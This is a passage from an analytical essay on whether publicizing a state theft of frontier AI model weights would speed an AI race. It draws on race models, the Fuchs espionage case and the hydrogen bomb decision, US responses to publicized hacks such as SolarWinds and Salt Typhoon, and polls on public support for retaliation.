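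Better detection can tempt a firm to let its rival stop first. This temptation matters most at intermediate trust, where it can destroy an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped early. Early stopping works again only when detection becomes fast enough. Partial news of a rival's hidden program could therefore be worse than either no news or a clear view of the program.

### A frontier that everyone shares

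*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has the most optimistic result about openness. It models several labs that divide their computing power among research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

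In the main version, three competing labs complete this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from an AI Futures Project scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at that speed. If a common rule set the same research share for each lab, chosen to maximize their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. These figures illustrate how the incentives combine and are not estimates of the real danger.

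Labs go too fast in this model because each can take the prize from the others by arriving earlier, and because each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. If every lab immediately publishes its research findings on AI capabilities, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. A lab that does more research moves every lab forward, including itself, so it faces the whole of the extra danger. With both reasons for hurrying gone, the labs slow to the pace that the common rule would have set.

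A theft may not calm a race as this seems to suggest, because it shares one finished model in one direction and leaves both sides' later research private. Gan lists related limits even for voluntary openness: a delay before publication gives a lab a head start, private research brings back the incentive to speed up, and published findings reach foreign rivals. Gan's model leaves out these rivals, who are the main concern in a state theft.

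Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all labs. Near the starting point of the main version of the model, if one lab slows slightly, the others don't respond at all. So even if the victim of a theft stayed careful, that would do little to slow other labs.

### How people behave in an experimental race

All of these results depend on players who calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified race. They paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but each one also raised their own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at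 least five rounds, and after that had a 20% chance of ending in each round.

The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, the two levels in the original plan. They had also predicted that people's general attitudes to risk would help explain their choices, and the data did not support that either.

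They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that a participant's odds of playing unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just done so, in the regressions with the most controls. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, although that result weakened with more controls.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players made fewer unsafe choices the further ahead they were, and more when they were behind. This pattern was statistically significant in one of the two fullest regressions (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

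The experiment also provides little evidence about secrecy, because participants could always see their opponent's moves. The setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas the models concern disasters that hurt everyone. Still, participants seemed to react more to what a rival had just done than to the size of the danger, which is relevant to a theft. A theft is a conspicuous hostile move, so it might provoke a response out of proportion to what the thief gained.

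### When only some of the players know

Each model here treats a developer or a state as one player with one set of beliefs, so none describes a theft that the authorities keep quiet. After such a theft, the thief, the victim company and the company's government know about it, but other developers in the same country and the public still believe the thief is as far behind as it was before.

The worked example roughly shows what could happen if the leader is among those who don't know about the theft. The leader's capability is 0.8, and the thief's has risen from 0.2 to 0.7. The leader still believes the gap is 0.6, so it keeps its safety level at 0.67 and performs at 0.13. The thief knows the true gap and can beat that with a safety level just under 0.57. It then wins the race, with about a 43% chance of disaster.

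If the leader had known, it would have cut its safety to 0.11 and kept its lead, with an 89% chance of disaster. The leader's ignorance makes disaster less likely in this race, but it also means that the thief wins the race. Whether that is a better outcome depends on how bad the thief's victory would be. In this example, the leader would rather have known, because at an enmity of 0.9 it prefers a small chance of winning safely to a much larger chance of the thief doing so.

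Leaving a leader uninformed can therefore keep it from rushing but make it complacent. A complacent developer may also neglect its own security and become the next victim. Its government could privately warn it and the other leading labs without telling the public. That would address the complacency, but it would also give each lab a reason to hurry, which the secrecy was meant to avoid.

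## Soviet atomic espionage and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The closest historical test of whether revealing a theft speeds up a race comes from early 1950. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, and on January 31 President Harry Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. On February 3, Americans learned that Britain had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Five weeks later, Truman secretly approved preparations for producing hydrogen bombs, which nobody yet knew how to build. Given the earlier test and announcement, this approval is hard to attribute to the news about Fuchs alone.

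Separating these causes requires knowing who had heard what, and when. Most of the dates below come from *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program, and from Galison and Bernstein's *In Any Light* (1989).

| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | The Soviet government |
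| September 3–22 | The United States detects and confirms the test | About 300 people by September 20 |
| September 23 | Truman announces the test | The public |
| October 5 | An AEC commissioner calls for an intensive hydrogen bomb program | Officials and scientists with clearance |
| November 18 | The Washington Post reports a senator's slip about the bomb | The public, in outline |
| January 27, 1950 | Fuchs signs a confession in London | Investigators |
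| January 31 | Truman announces that hydrogen bomb work will continue | The public |
| February 1–2 | Truman and the AEC learn about Fuchs | Senior officials |
| February 3 | News of the arrest breaks | The public |
| March 10 | Truman approves preparations for production | Senior officials |

### Announcing the Soviet bomb

An Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected the first traces of radioactivity. On September 19, a panel of scientists concluded that the traces were consistent with an atomic bomb. The AEC wanted to tell the public at once. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner who sat on the panel, thought a leak was inevitable because so many people already knew.

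Truman first wanted to keep the discovery of the Soviet test secret to avoid causing panic, according to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021). He hesitated to announce it because Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes threatened at home, the UN General Assembly was meeting, and he was not certain that the Soviets had a bomb. His advisers replied that the Soviets would probably announce the test soon anyway, and that the United States would look better if it spoke first. In the statement he released on September 23, Truman mentioned only an "atomic explosion" and reminded Americans that scientists had never expected the US monopoly to last.

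Washington was more agitated than the press, which stayed fairly calm. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the program for Congress, heard the news at a briefing that morning, and there was vague talk of reprisals. Gordon Dean, an AEC commissioner, thought the agency was unusually well prepared, but that the committee and the public would still expect specific new proposals from it. The AEC then mostly proposed enlarging its existing plans, with more uranium and more plants for making bomb material. A plan to expand production had been in draft before the announcement.

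The hydrogen bomb was a bigger step. On October 5, Lewis Strauss, another commissioner, made the first recorded recommendation for an intensive program to build it. Truman had announced the Soviet test by then, but Strauss had known since at least September 14 that a test had probably taken place, and scientists confirmed it on September 19. He would have had the same reason to act if Truman had said nothing. The announcement had more effect on people who first learned of the test from it, and on the expectation in Congress that someone would act.

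### A debate that was only half secret

Scientists expected the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the "Super", to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. On October 30, the AEC's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed developing it. They doubted it would work, feared it would take resources from the atomic bomb program, and thought it could become a weapon of genocide. The commissioners split 3–2 against it.

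The military's case for the hydrogen bomb rested on what the Soviets might be able to build and didn't depend on espionage. On November 23, more than two months before Fuchs confessed, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable".

By then the subject had leaked. In a televised debate on November 1, Senator Edwin Johnson had argued against loosening atomic secrecy. To show why, he told viewers that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as destructive as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and that this was "top secret". Almost nobody noticed until The Washington Post put the remark on its front page on November 18. Truman was furious and barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the bomb in public, but more stories appeared in January.

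These leaks clearly affected the timing. On January 19, Truman let Secretary of State Dean Acheson know that he wanted a recommendation soon because public discussion was spreading. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, recounts this episode in The New York Review of Books. When Acheson and two colleagues brought the recommendation on January 31, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said there was no choice.

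It is less clear whether the leaks also affected the answer. Truman told David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman and the last commissioner still firmly opposed, that the country could have re-examined the question quietly if Senator Johnson had kept his mouth shut. Truman said that after so much excited talk in Congress and elsewhere, he had no alternative but to go ahead. Wellerstein takes this as a sign that the leak forced Truman's decision. But Truman was explaining himself to someone he had overruled, which gave him a reason to blame somebody else. Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable given Truman's own inclinations, his trust in Acheson and his concern about Congress and public opinion. Publicity added to that concern, and it probably made a likely decision come weeks or months sooner.

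Secrecy also harmed the decision. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, but that nobody gave him the option of proposing that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Neither side could be sure of having the weapon without a test, and the United States had just shown that it could detect a Soviet explosion from outside Soviet territory. Two of Oppenheimer's colleagues, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had put the core of this idea in a minority report, but nobody asked them to develop it. Newspapers had reported enough to create pressure for a decision, while the people who best understood the alternatives were under orders not to talk.

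### Who knew about Fuchs on January 31?

According to several accounts, Truman or his advisers had Fuchs in mind when they made the decision. A 2013 post on Oxford University Press's blog says Truman learned of Fuchs's confession just days before the January meeting. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* describes the advisers tensely discussing what the Soviets might have learned from Fuchs. Herbert York, a physicist who wrote a history of the decision, also believed the advisers knew about Fuchs.

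Galison and Bernstein reject this. They date Truman's discovery to February 1, citing an FBI memorandum, and say that no contemporary evidence supports York's version and much contradicts it. Lilienthal's diary is hard to reconcile with York's claim, because he wrote "The roof fell in today" on February 2, after Strauss had told him about Fuchs. The account in Time also wrongly describes Lilienthal as voting against the bomb, when he reluctantly joined a unanimous recommendation. Acheson was still learning basic facts on February 3, when he wrote to an aide that he had just learned of Fuchs's return to the United States in 1947, according to a note held by the Truman Library (1950).

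FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told Congress that the bureau had been working on the case with the British for ten months, according to *Testimony by F.B.I. Director* (1950) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The investigation was therefore under way during the whole hydrogen bomb debate, and it is hard to rule out that a hint reached someone taking part. Even so, officials' written arguments were about Soviet capability. Truman also ordered a broad strategic review on January 31, and its terms of reference, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, cite the bombs the Soviets had or might soon have and don't mention spies.

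So the January decision can't be evidence that revealing a theft speeds up a race. The Soviet test prompted the decision, and leaks about the American debate added urgency.

### From the arrest to the March order

The March order is a better test, because everyone involved knew about Fuchs by then. The January decision had left open how much to spend and how fast to go. On March 10, Truman secretly agreed to prepare for production without waiting to find out whether the bomb would work.

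Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, say the revelations about Fuchs definitely influenced this order, and that public disclosure was a major factor in rallying support for Truman's program. Galison and Bernstein agree that the case helped push Truman. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb in April 1946, and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, Strauss, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee, assumed the worst about what he had passed on. Military officials concluded that the country was in a desperate race. Senator Millard Tydings said publicly that Fuchs had saved the Soviet hydrogen bomb program perhaps a year or more.

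One good reason to give Fuchs less credit is a pessimistic military study from February 10 of how well American bombers could carry out an atomic attack. The historian David Rosenberg treats such studies as central to Truman's thinking, because doubts about the existing plan made a much bigger bomb more attractive.

Most of the March program had also been proposed before Fuchs confessed. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that the director of Los Alamos proposed a six-day working week after the Soviet test. Los Alamos adopted it in March. Hewlett and Duncan report that by January 20, a week before Fuchs signed his confession, the Joint Committee had concluded that the country should start building production plants for the hydrogen bomb while tests of its feasibility were still under way. Truman approved a very similar plan seven weeks later. The Fuchs case seems to have helped an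 existing proposal win approval sooner, and perhaps more completely, than it otherwise would have.

It is unclear how much of that help came from publicity. Truman and the commissioners had the news only one or two days before the newspapers did, too short a time to show what they would have done if the arrest had stayed secret. But there is little evidence that public pressure drove the order. The order was secret, so nobody outside the government could applaud it. On February 9, six days after the news broke, Truman told reporters that he saw no need for a new approach to the Soviet Union and no use in getting steamed up, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists.

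Public opinion doesn't fit the story of a frightened electorate either, since Americans seem to have become more willing to negotiate while their government was speeding up work on the bomb. In a poll taken around January 31, they supported building it by 73% to 18%, but split almost evenly on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. In a separate poll in March, after Fuchs had been in the news for weeks, 68% wanted to try for international control before going ahead and 23% did not. The questions may have differed between the two polls, and most people expected an attempt at agreement to fail.

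The news affected scientists, but less than its promoters hoped. Strauss told Hoover that it would make people in Fuchs's profession "very careful of what they say publicly", which would have suited Strauss, since many of them opposed the bomb. The physicist Edward Teller, the bomb's leading advocate, used the case to call colleagues back to the weapons laboratories. Strauss also planned to show parts of the confession to Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, and expected others to follow once Bethe was persuaded. Bethe did not change his mind about the bomb, and he and other holdouts agreed to help only after war broke out in Korea that summer. Los Alamos was still struggling to recruit theorists at the end of March, so Truman had ordered a faster program before the laboratory had the people to carry it out.

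### What Fuchs had actually given away

The alarm about Fuchs was mistaken on the most important point, because the 1946 hydrogen bomb design he knew wouldn't have worked. Calculations at Los Alamos showed this within months of Truman's order. In a secret history written in 1952, Bethe said that every important point of the 1946 program had been wrong, and that the Soviets would have wasted a great deal of effort if they had followed Fuchs's information.

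Oppenheimer suspected that Fuchs's information was of little use to the Soviets. On February 27, 1950, he told a meeting of State and Defense officials that if the Soviets had made any progress with it, "they were marvelous indeed". He could not say this publicly because Truman had barred anyone in the program from discussing the bomb, so senators and newspapers could describe the loss as they liked. In the race models, a leader who overestimates a thief's gains cuts safety more than the theft warrants. The United States similarly put more money and effort into the hydrogen bomb than the theft warranted. By early summer, the reactors needed to make tritium, a scarce fuel for the proposed bomb, were estimated to cost $250 million, and making tritium used reactor time that could have produced plutonium for atomic bombs.

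It isn't clear that hurrying brought the bomb forward by much. The design that worked came from Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in early 1951, through what Bethe called a series of accidents. A larger program may have made those accidents more likely, but a presidential order couldn't determine when they happened. York concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test before starting and still caught up in time. Bundy finds York's technical argument convincing, but thinks no president could have survived the wait politically.

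The American race to build the hydrogen bomb may even have helped the Soviet Union. Hirsch and Mathews argue that fallout from the first American test, in November 1952, could have shown Soviet scientists that the fuel had been strongly compressed, which was the key to the new design. Bethe agreed that a competent group could have worked this out. The argument is based on the physics and the timing, not on Soviet records. If it is right, the test revealed more about the hydrogen bomb than Fuchs did.

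### Venona and the cost of silence

Fuchs became a public case because he confessed. According to an article on the history site Bunk, US Army codebreakers identified another Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, as a Soviet source in 1949. They had been reading parts of old Soviet intelligence cables in a project now known as Venona. Hall did not confess, and the government never prosecuted him. It could hardly have convicted him without revealing the cables, which it kept secret until 1995.

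Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a federal commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, argued that this silence made the American conflict over spies much worse. Officials had proof of Soviet espionage and, in many cases, of who was involved. Because they kept it secret, some people went on denying genuine cases, while Senator Joseph McCarthy and others could accuse innocent people. The Soviets had already learned of the codebreaking from their own agents, so the secrecy mostly kept the truth from Americans.

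Moynihan's argument is convincing about individuals but less so about the national mood. Americans argued for decades over the guilt of Julius Rosenberg, whom the government executed for espionage in 1953, until the release of the cables largely settled the matter. But the evidence against Fuchs was about as strong as evidence in a spy case can be, and it did not calm the public. Newspapers announced that he had given away the hydrogen bomb, and McCarthy launched his campaign with a speech six days after the arrest became public. The cables would also have left much in dispute, since the codebreakers had read only some of them and many people appeared only under cover names. Releasing them in 1950 would probably have shortened the disputes over individuals, but it might have made that year's panic worse.

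### Where the comparison with weights breaks down

The Soviet Union stole instructions for building an atomic bomb, but it still needed reactors, uranium and years of work before its first test in 1949. The hydrogen bomb information it stole did not lead to a working weapon. By contrast, a thief can run stolen weights as soon as it has enough chips. Alarm about what the thief has would therefore usually be more justified than it was in 1950, and a government would have much less time to decide how to respond.

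In 1949 the American hydrogen bomb program was still a low priority, as it had been since the war, so Truman could speed it up by adding money, people and reactors. Frontier AI developers are already racing, so if a revealed theft made them go faster still, more of the extra speed would probably have to come from cutting back on testing and other precautions.

The American nuclear program also belonged entirely to the government, which had taken control of it under a 1946 law. Truman could order the program to change its pace and order everyone working on it to stay silent. AI companies own their models and decide when to train and release them, so a president who wanted them to hurry, or to stay quiet about a theft, would have to bargain with them or find legal powers to compel them.

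The AEC also had no American competitor. Truman and the commissioners set the pace of its work, and they learned of both the Soviet test and Fuchs's spying before the newspapers did, which is a large part of why publicity added so little. Several American companies now set the pace of AI development, and publicity could do more to hurry any that had not been privately warned.

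## How publicized hacks create pressure to retaliate

Britain could imprison Fuchs for spying, but it could not as easily punish the Soviet Union. Governments now have more ways to punish a state that steals secrets, and writers on cyber conflict often assume that publicity will push governments to use them. Zócalo Public Square's *Why It's So Hard to Stop a Cyberattack* predicts that the pressure to respond to a major attack would be immediate and probably intense. If the same is true of theft, revealing that a rival has stolen a frontier model's weights could start a cycle of retaliation alongside the AI race.

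Past cases only partly support the idea that publicized hacks create pressure to retaliate. The US government responded visibly to most of the best-known hacks of American targets, but its responses were usually slow and mild, and it did least when China was responsible.

### From exposure to response

Retaliation here means anything a government does to punish the state it blames. The mildest forms are public denunciations, indictments of individual hackers and expulsions of diplomats. Sanctions and trade restrictions are harsher, and cyberattacks and military force are the most severe. In 2019 The Washington Post contrasted the Obama administration, which preferred sanctions and indictments because they were unlikely to start an exchange of cyberattacks, with the first Trump administration, which had carried out cyberattacks against Russia and Iran.

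Publicizing a hack puts pressure on officials to retaliate because they then have to explain doing nothing. While only they know about the hack, they can do nothing without ever having to defend that choice.

Officials must next decide whether to publicly name the culprit. In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, Egloff and Smeets describe this as a complex decision with many trade-offs, which requires officials to understand the wider geopolitical situation as well as the intrusion. Once the government names a state, legislators and journalists will ask what the president plans to do about it. They can easily demand a tough response because they won't have to manage the consequences.

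Leaders also face audience costs, the loss of political support at home for backing down after a public challenge or threat. In the standard theory, voters punish a leader who publicly threatens a rival and then does nothing, because the leader looks weak or unreliable. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that leaders can also face a belligerence cost, meaning that voters punish them for threatening force in the first place, whether or not they carry out the threat.

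This is the weakest step in the argument, because presidents commit themselves to retaliating when they publicly promise it, and they can respond to news of a hack without doing so. Joe Biden made such a promise as president-elect in December 2020, when he said he would impose "substantial costs" on those responsible for the SolarWinds hack.

A leader under pressure at home has a reason to choose a visible response. According to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), the United States revealed in June 2019 that it had planted malware in Russia's electrical grid, as a deterrent. The disclosure gave Russia a reason to look for the malware, so disclosing it made sense only if the United States valued a visible response more than keeping its access.

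### Five hacks compared

All five of these hacks became public, and in four of them the US government named a state.

| Hack | Became public | State named | Who demanded what | Public response | Delay from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | November 2014, when the hackers announced it | North Korea, December 2014 | Senator John McCain called it an act of war | Sanctions on 3 organizations and 10 people | Under 6 weeks |
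| Office of Personnel Management (OPM) | June 2015, by the agency | None formally | Legislators wanted the agency's director to resign | None against China | – |
| 2016 election | June 2016, in the press | Russia, October 2016 | McCain and Senator Lindsey Graham wanted tougher sanctions | 35 expulsions, sanctions on intelligence agencies | Over 6 months |
| SolarWinds | December 2020, by a security firm | Russia, informally in December and formally in April 2021 | Politicians in both parties called for retaliation | 10 expulsions, sanctions on companies, limits on buying Russian debt | 4 months |
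| Salt Typhoon | September 2024, in the press | China, October 2024 | The incoming national security adviser, Mike Waltz, wanted higher costs for China | Sanctions on one company | Nearly 4 months |

The Sony case fits the theory best. The hackers destroyed data, leaked private emails and threatened cinemas that planned to show a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. President Barack Obama rejected McCain's language and called the attack "cyber vandalism", but he also promised a proportional response, and sanctions on three organizations and ten individuals followed two weeks later. The sanctions were largely for show, since all three organizations were already under American sanctions and officials said the individuals had not necessarily taken part in the hack. North Korea was also easy to punish because it had almost no trade with the United States to lose.

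Of the five hacks, the OPM hack most resembles a theft of weights, because the intruders quietly copied something valuable and damaged nothing. They took records on 21.5 million people, mostly from background checks for security clearances. Congress directed much of its anger at the agency that had lost the data, and the agency's director resigned five weeks after the announcement. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said one had to salute the Chinese for what they had done. The government never formally accused China, so Obama had no public threat to carry out.

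That September, the administration was considering sanctions on China over a different problem, the theft of American companies' trade secrets. Fortune (2015) noted that these would have been the first use of an order Obama had signed earlier that year to freeze foreign hackers' assets. President Xi Jinping was due to visit soon, and an envoy of his met the secretary of state and other senior officials in Washington. The administration imposed no sanctions before the visit. Obama first used the order in December 2016, against Russia.

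The 2016 hackers published the emails they stole, so the government was dealing with election interference as well as spying. Obama still waited until seven weeks after the vote to retaliate, partly because he didn't want to seem to be helping Hillary Clinton. After SolarWinds, in which Russian intelligence got into government agencies and large companies through widely used software, the delay had more to do with the change of president. Donald Trump played down the hack, while Biden promised to punish it. Biden did so in April, but the package also covered Russian election interference, so it is hard to tell how much of it was a response to the hack.

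Caution explains much of this slowness. In *Restraint under Conditions of Uncertainty* (2021), Kaminska argues that American officials hold back because in cyberspace they could easily blame the wrong state, or launch a response that spreads beyond its target and harms the United States. Both risks remain after a hack becomes public, and public impatience may make blaming the wrong state more likely by leaving less time to investigate.

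*The escalation inversion and other oddities of situational cyber stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) describes the wider disagreement over whether hacking leads to worse conflict. Pessimists point out that states have already disrupted hospitals, a power grid in winter and national elections, and are getting closer to killing people or causing major destruction outside wartime. Optimists reply that no state has responded to these attacks with armed force. The five cases fit the optimists' view and show that exposure alone isn't enough to produce a severe response. But they provide little evidence about what a theft kept secret would have provoked, because there is no matching set of hacks that the government discovered and kept quiet.

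### Holding back over Salt Typhoon

In the long-running Salt Typhoon operation, hackers linked to China broke into telephone companies in the United States and elsewhere. They reportedly targeted the phones of Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, during the 2024 campaign. If publicity and personal grievance were enough to force a leader to retaliate, they should have forced Trump to.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration sanctioned a Chinese company over the campaign. The Trump administration planned to go further by sanctioning China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, and contractors the agency allegedly used. On December 3, 2025, the Financial Times reported that the administration had halted the plan. Current and former officials said the plan had been "put on hold" to protect improved relations with Beijing, according to Firstpost's *US halts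 plans to sanction China's spy agency*. Trump and Xi had met in South Korea on October 30, and the two countries had agreed to a trade truce. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) adds that the administration also decided against major new export controls on China.

Several outlets carried the story, but they all repeated one newspaper's account of what unnamed officials said, so the number of articles doesn't make it more reliable. Later reporting does support the general pattern. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported, from its own unnamed sources, that before a meeting between the two presidents planned for April 2026, the administration shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to US data centers. The administration also put on hold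 a proposed ban on sales of TP-Link routers.

Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) explains that the administration cared more about trade than about its promise to strike back at state hackers. China is the biggest adversary of the United States in cyberspace and also the country with the most economic leverage over it. According to the theory of audience costs, breaking the promise to strike back should have hurt the administration. If it did, the harm was evidently smaller than the harm of losing the trade truce.

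This case is limited evidence because the decision came more than a year after the first press reports, when most people had stopped paying attention. A president who had just announced the theft of a leading AI model would choose a response in the first days or weeks, when demands for retaliation are strongest. The Sony sanctions came that quickly, but probably no president would treat China like North Korea, even under that pressure.

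### What voters say they want

In polling for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, Leffel found that Americans of both parties regard cyberattacks as a critical threat but disagree about where they rank among the steps toward conventional war. Their answers also depend on what a survey counts as retaliation.

Shortly after the SolarWinds hack became public, researchers asked 2,500 Americans which response they would most prefer. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42% chose an offensive response (a cyberattack or physical force), 42% chose sanctions, 9% a public denunciation and 6% no response. The article describes this as reluctance to retaliate, which is fair if retaliation means an attack, but about 84% wanted either an attack or sanctions.

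The exact split is uncertain because the article also reports that 59% of men and 40% of women favored an offensive response. Those figures can't average 42% unless nearly everyone in the sample was a woman, so the true share may be closer to half.

Two other results from this poll are relevant to a theft of weights. When asked about a Russian-sponsored "physical, in-person attack" that led to the theft of large amounts of personal data, more than two-thirds of respondents wanted offensive retaliation. The theft was similar, but the way it happened changed the response, though the word "attack" may explain part of the difference. Among people who had seen some or a lot of news about SolarWinds, 39% wanted a cyberattack in response, compared with 27% of those who had seen less. People who follow the news may already be more hawkish, so this difference doesn't show that coverage changed anyone's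 mind.

An experiment described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) found more restraint. It gave a crisis scenario to 800 people recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred offensive options that would escalate the crisis. The difference may be partly because these respondents faced an imaginary crisis, whereas SolarWinds was a real hack for which Russia had already been accused.

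Kreps and Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate against a cyber operation than against a physical one with the same effects. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, think this is because cyber operations are usually covert. They varied an attack's method, its damage, how long the victim took to identify the attacker, and how certain the identification was. Late or uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation against both cyber and physical attacks. The amount of damage had no detectable effect on support, which was high throughout.

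That last result conflicts with other experiments. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) asked people to judge hypothetical attacks with many features varied at random. Respondents favored retaliation in kind and backed stronger measures as the harm increased. In *Warring from the virtual to the real*, Kreps and Das found that support for airstrikes rose sharply if a cyberattack killed Americans. When both political parties agreed on who was responsible, support rose less, but for a wider range of responses.

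Each explanation gives officials a different reason to expect public pressure. If harm matters most, the public reaction to stolen weights will depend on how officials and reporters describe the loss, since few voters can judge it for themselves. If covertness matters most, the reaction will depend more on how quickly and confidently the government names a culprit. In that case, waiting for firm proof before announcing a theft makes a government more credible but also strengthens demands that it act.

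Doubt about who carried out a hack may reduce public support for retaliation less when the suspect is China. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) report an experiment with 2,025 Americans. Less certain attribution generally lowered support for retaliation, but the effect was weaker when the suspect was a rival than when it was an ally.

Future officers are closer than voters to the people who would plan a military response. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, how they would respond to an attack that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed one, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor. Cadets counted as escalating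 if they answered a cyberattack with physical force, or answered a group's attack by targeting the state behind it.

After a cyberattack, 40.7% of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. An armed attack by Iran's own army was already at the top of the scale, so cadets who read about one could not escalate. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the cadets' choices with the results expected from random choices. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% escalated, compared with 43% expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, 9% escalated, compared with 29% expected by chance.

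The cadets also preferred less severe responses to cyberattacks. With other factors held constant, a cyberattack lowered the share who wanted to respond with a physical attack on a state by about 8 percentage points. About a third of cadets still wanted to answer a cyberattack with some kind of physical force. Since every version of the scenario involved casualties, the experiment is a poor guide to reactions to a theft in which nobody is hurt.

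Leaders may also be able to satisfy voters with a limited cyberattack. In *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (Shandler 2026), participants judged a president who had threatened force and then used either cyber or conventional means. They accepted even brief cyberattacks with little practical effect as forceful enough to keep the promise. This is consistent with the evidence of public restraint, because the president in the study had already made a threat. It suggests that a president who has made too strong a threat can follow through without going to war.

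That option works only if the other side recognizes the retaliation as symbolic. Chinese officials who found intruders in their networks shortly after an American accusation might reasonably fear sabotage, especially if the networks were in a data center used for AI.

### Would stolen weights count as ordinary spying?

States spy on each other constantly and mostly accept it. Scholars generally regard hacks like SolarWinds as this kind of spying, according to The National Interest, and a hack that falls short of a use of force gives the victim no right of self-defense under international law. After the OPM hack, Michael Hayden, a former head of both the NSA and the CIA, said he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records given the chance. He thought the shame belonged to the United States for failing to protect its own personnel records. An intelligence chief could say much the same about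 a stolen model, particularly if the developer had ignored security warnings.

The victim of a weight theft would be a company, and the United States has long insisted that stealing from companies for commercial gain is different from spying on governments. It indicted five Chinese military officers on that basis in 2014. Stealing frontier weights fits neither category well. A Chinese agency that used a stolen model to find software vulnerabilities could call it intelligence work, while a Chinese company that used the same copy to improve its products would be engaging in the commercial theft Washington objects to.

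The damage from stolen weights also continues after the theft. A stolen model can keep finding vulnerabilities or helping with research for as long as it stays competitive, whereas stolen personnel files only store information, which becomes less useful as people move or retire. That gives officials grounds to call the theft of a model a strategic loss, and how they describe it could matter as much as the facts. After SolarWinds, Biden spoke of a "cyberattack" and Senator Mitt Romney of an "invasion", although the hackers had mainly been gathering intelligence.

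The surveys suggest that public pressure to retaliate would be moderate at first. A remote theft of weights kills nobody, and the victim may take months to discover it and identify the thief. These conditions all tend to reduce demands for force. The public would probably be angrier if an employee carried the weights out of the building for a foreign state. A later attack on a hospital or power grid would probably also cause more anger if investigators traced it to the stolen model, because the theft would then have led to people being harmed.

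Leal and Musgrave found that people favor retaliation in kind, but that would suit this case poorly because answering a theft with a theft means more spying, which voters can't see. Indictments and sanctions on hackers are visible but wouldn't stop the thief from running the stolen model. Tighter chip controls would be the most useful response for the victim because they are visible and would limit how widely the thief could use the model. But they are among the measures that Washington gave up to protect the truce.

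A president who wants to look strong without confronting Beijing or risking that truce could instead promise that American companies will build the next model faster. That promise would directly intensify the race, but none of these surveys included it as an option.

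## Naming and shaming as a deterrent to further theft

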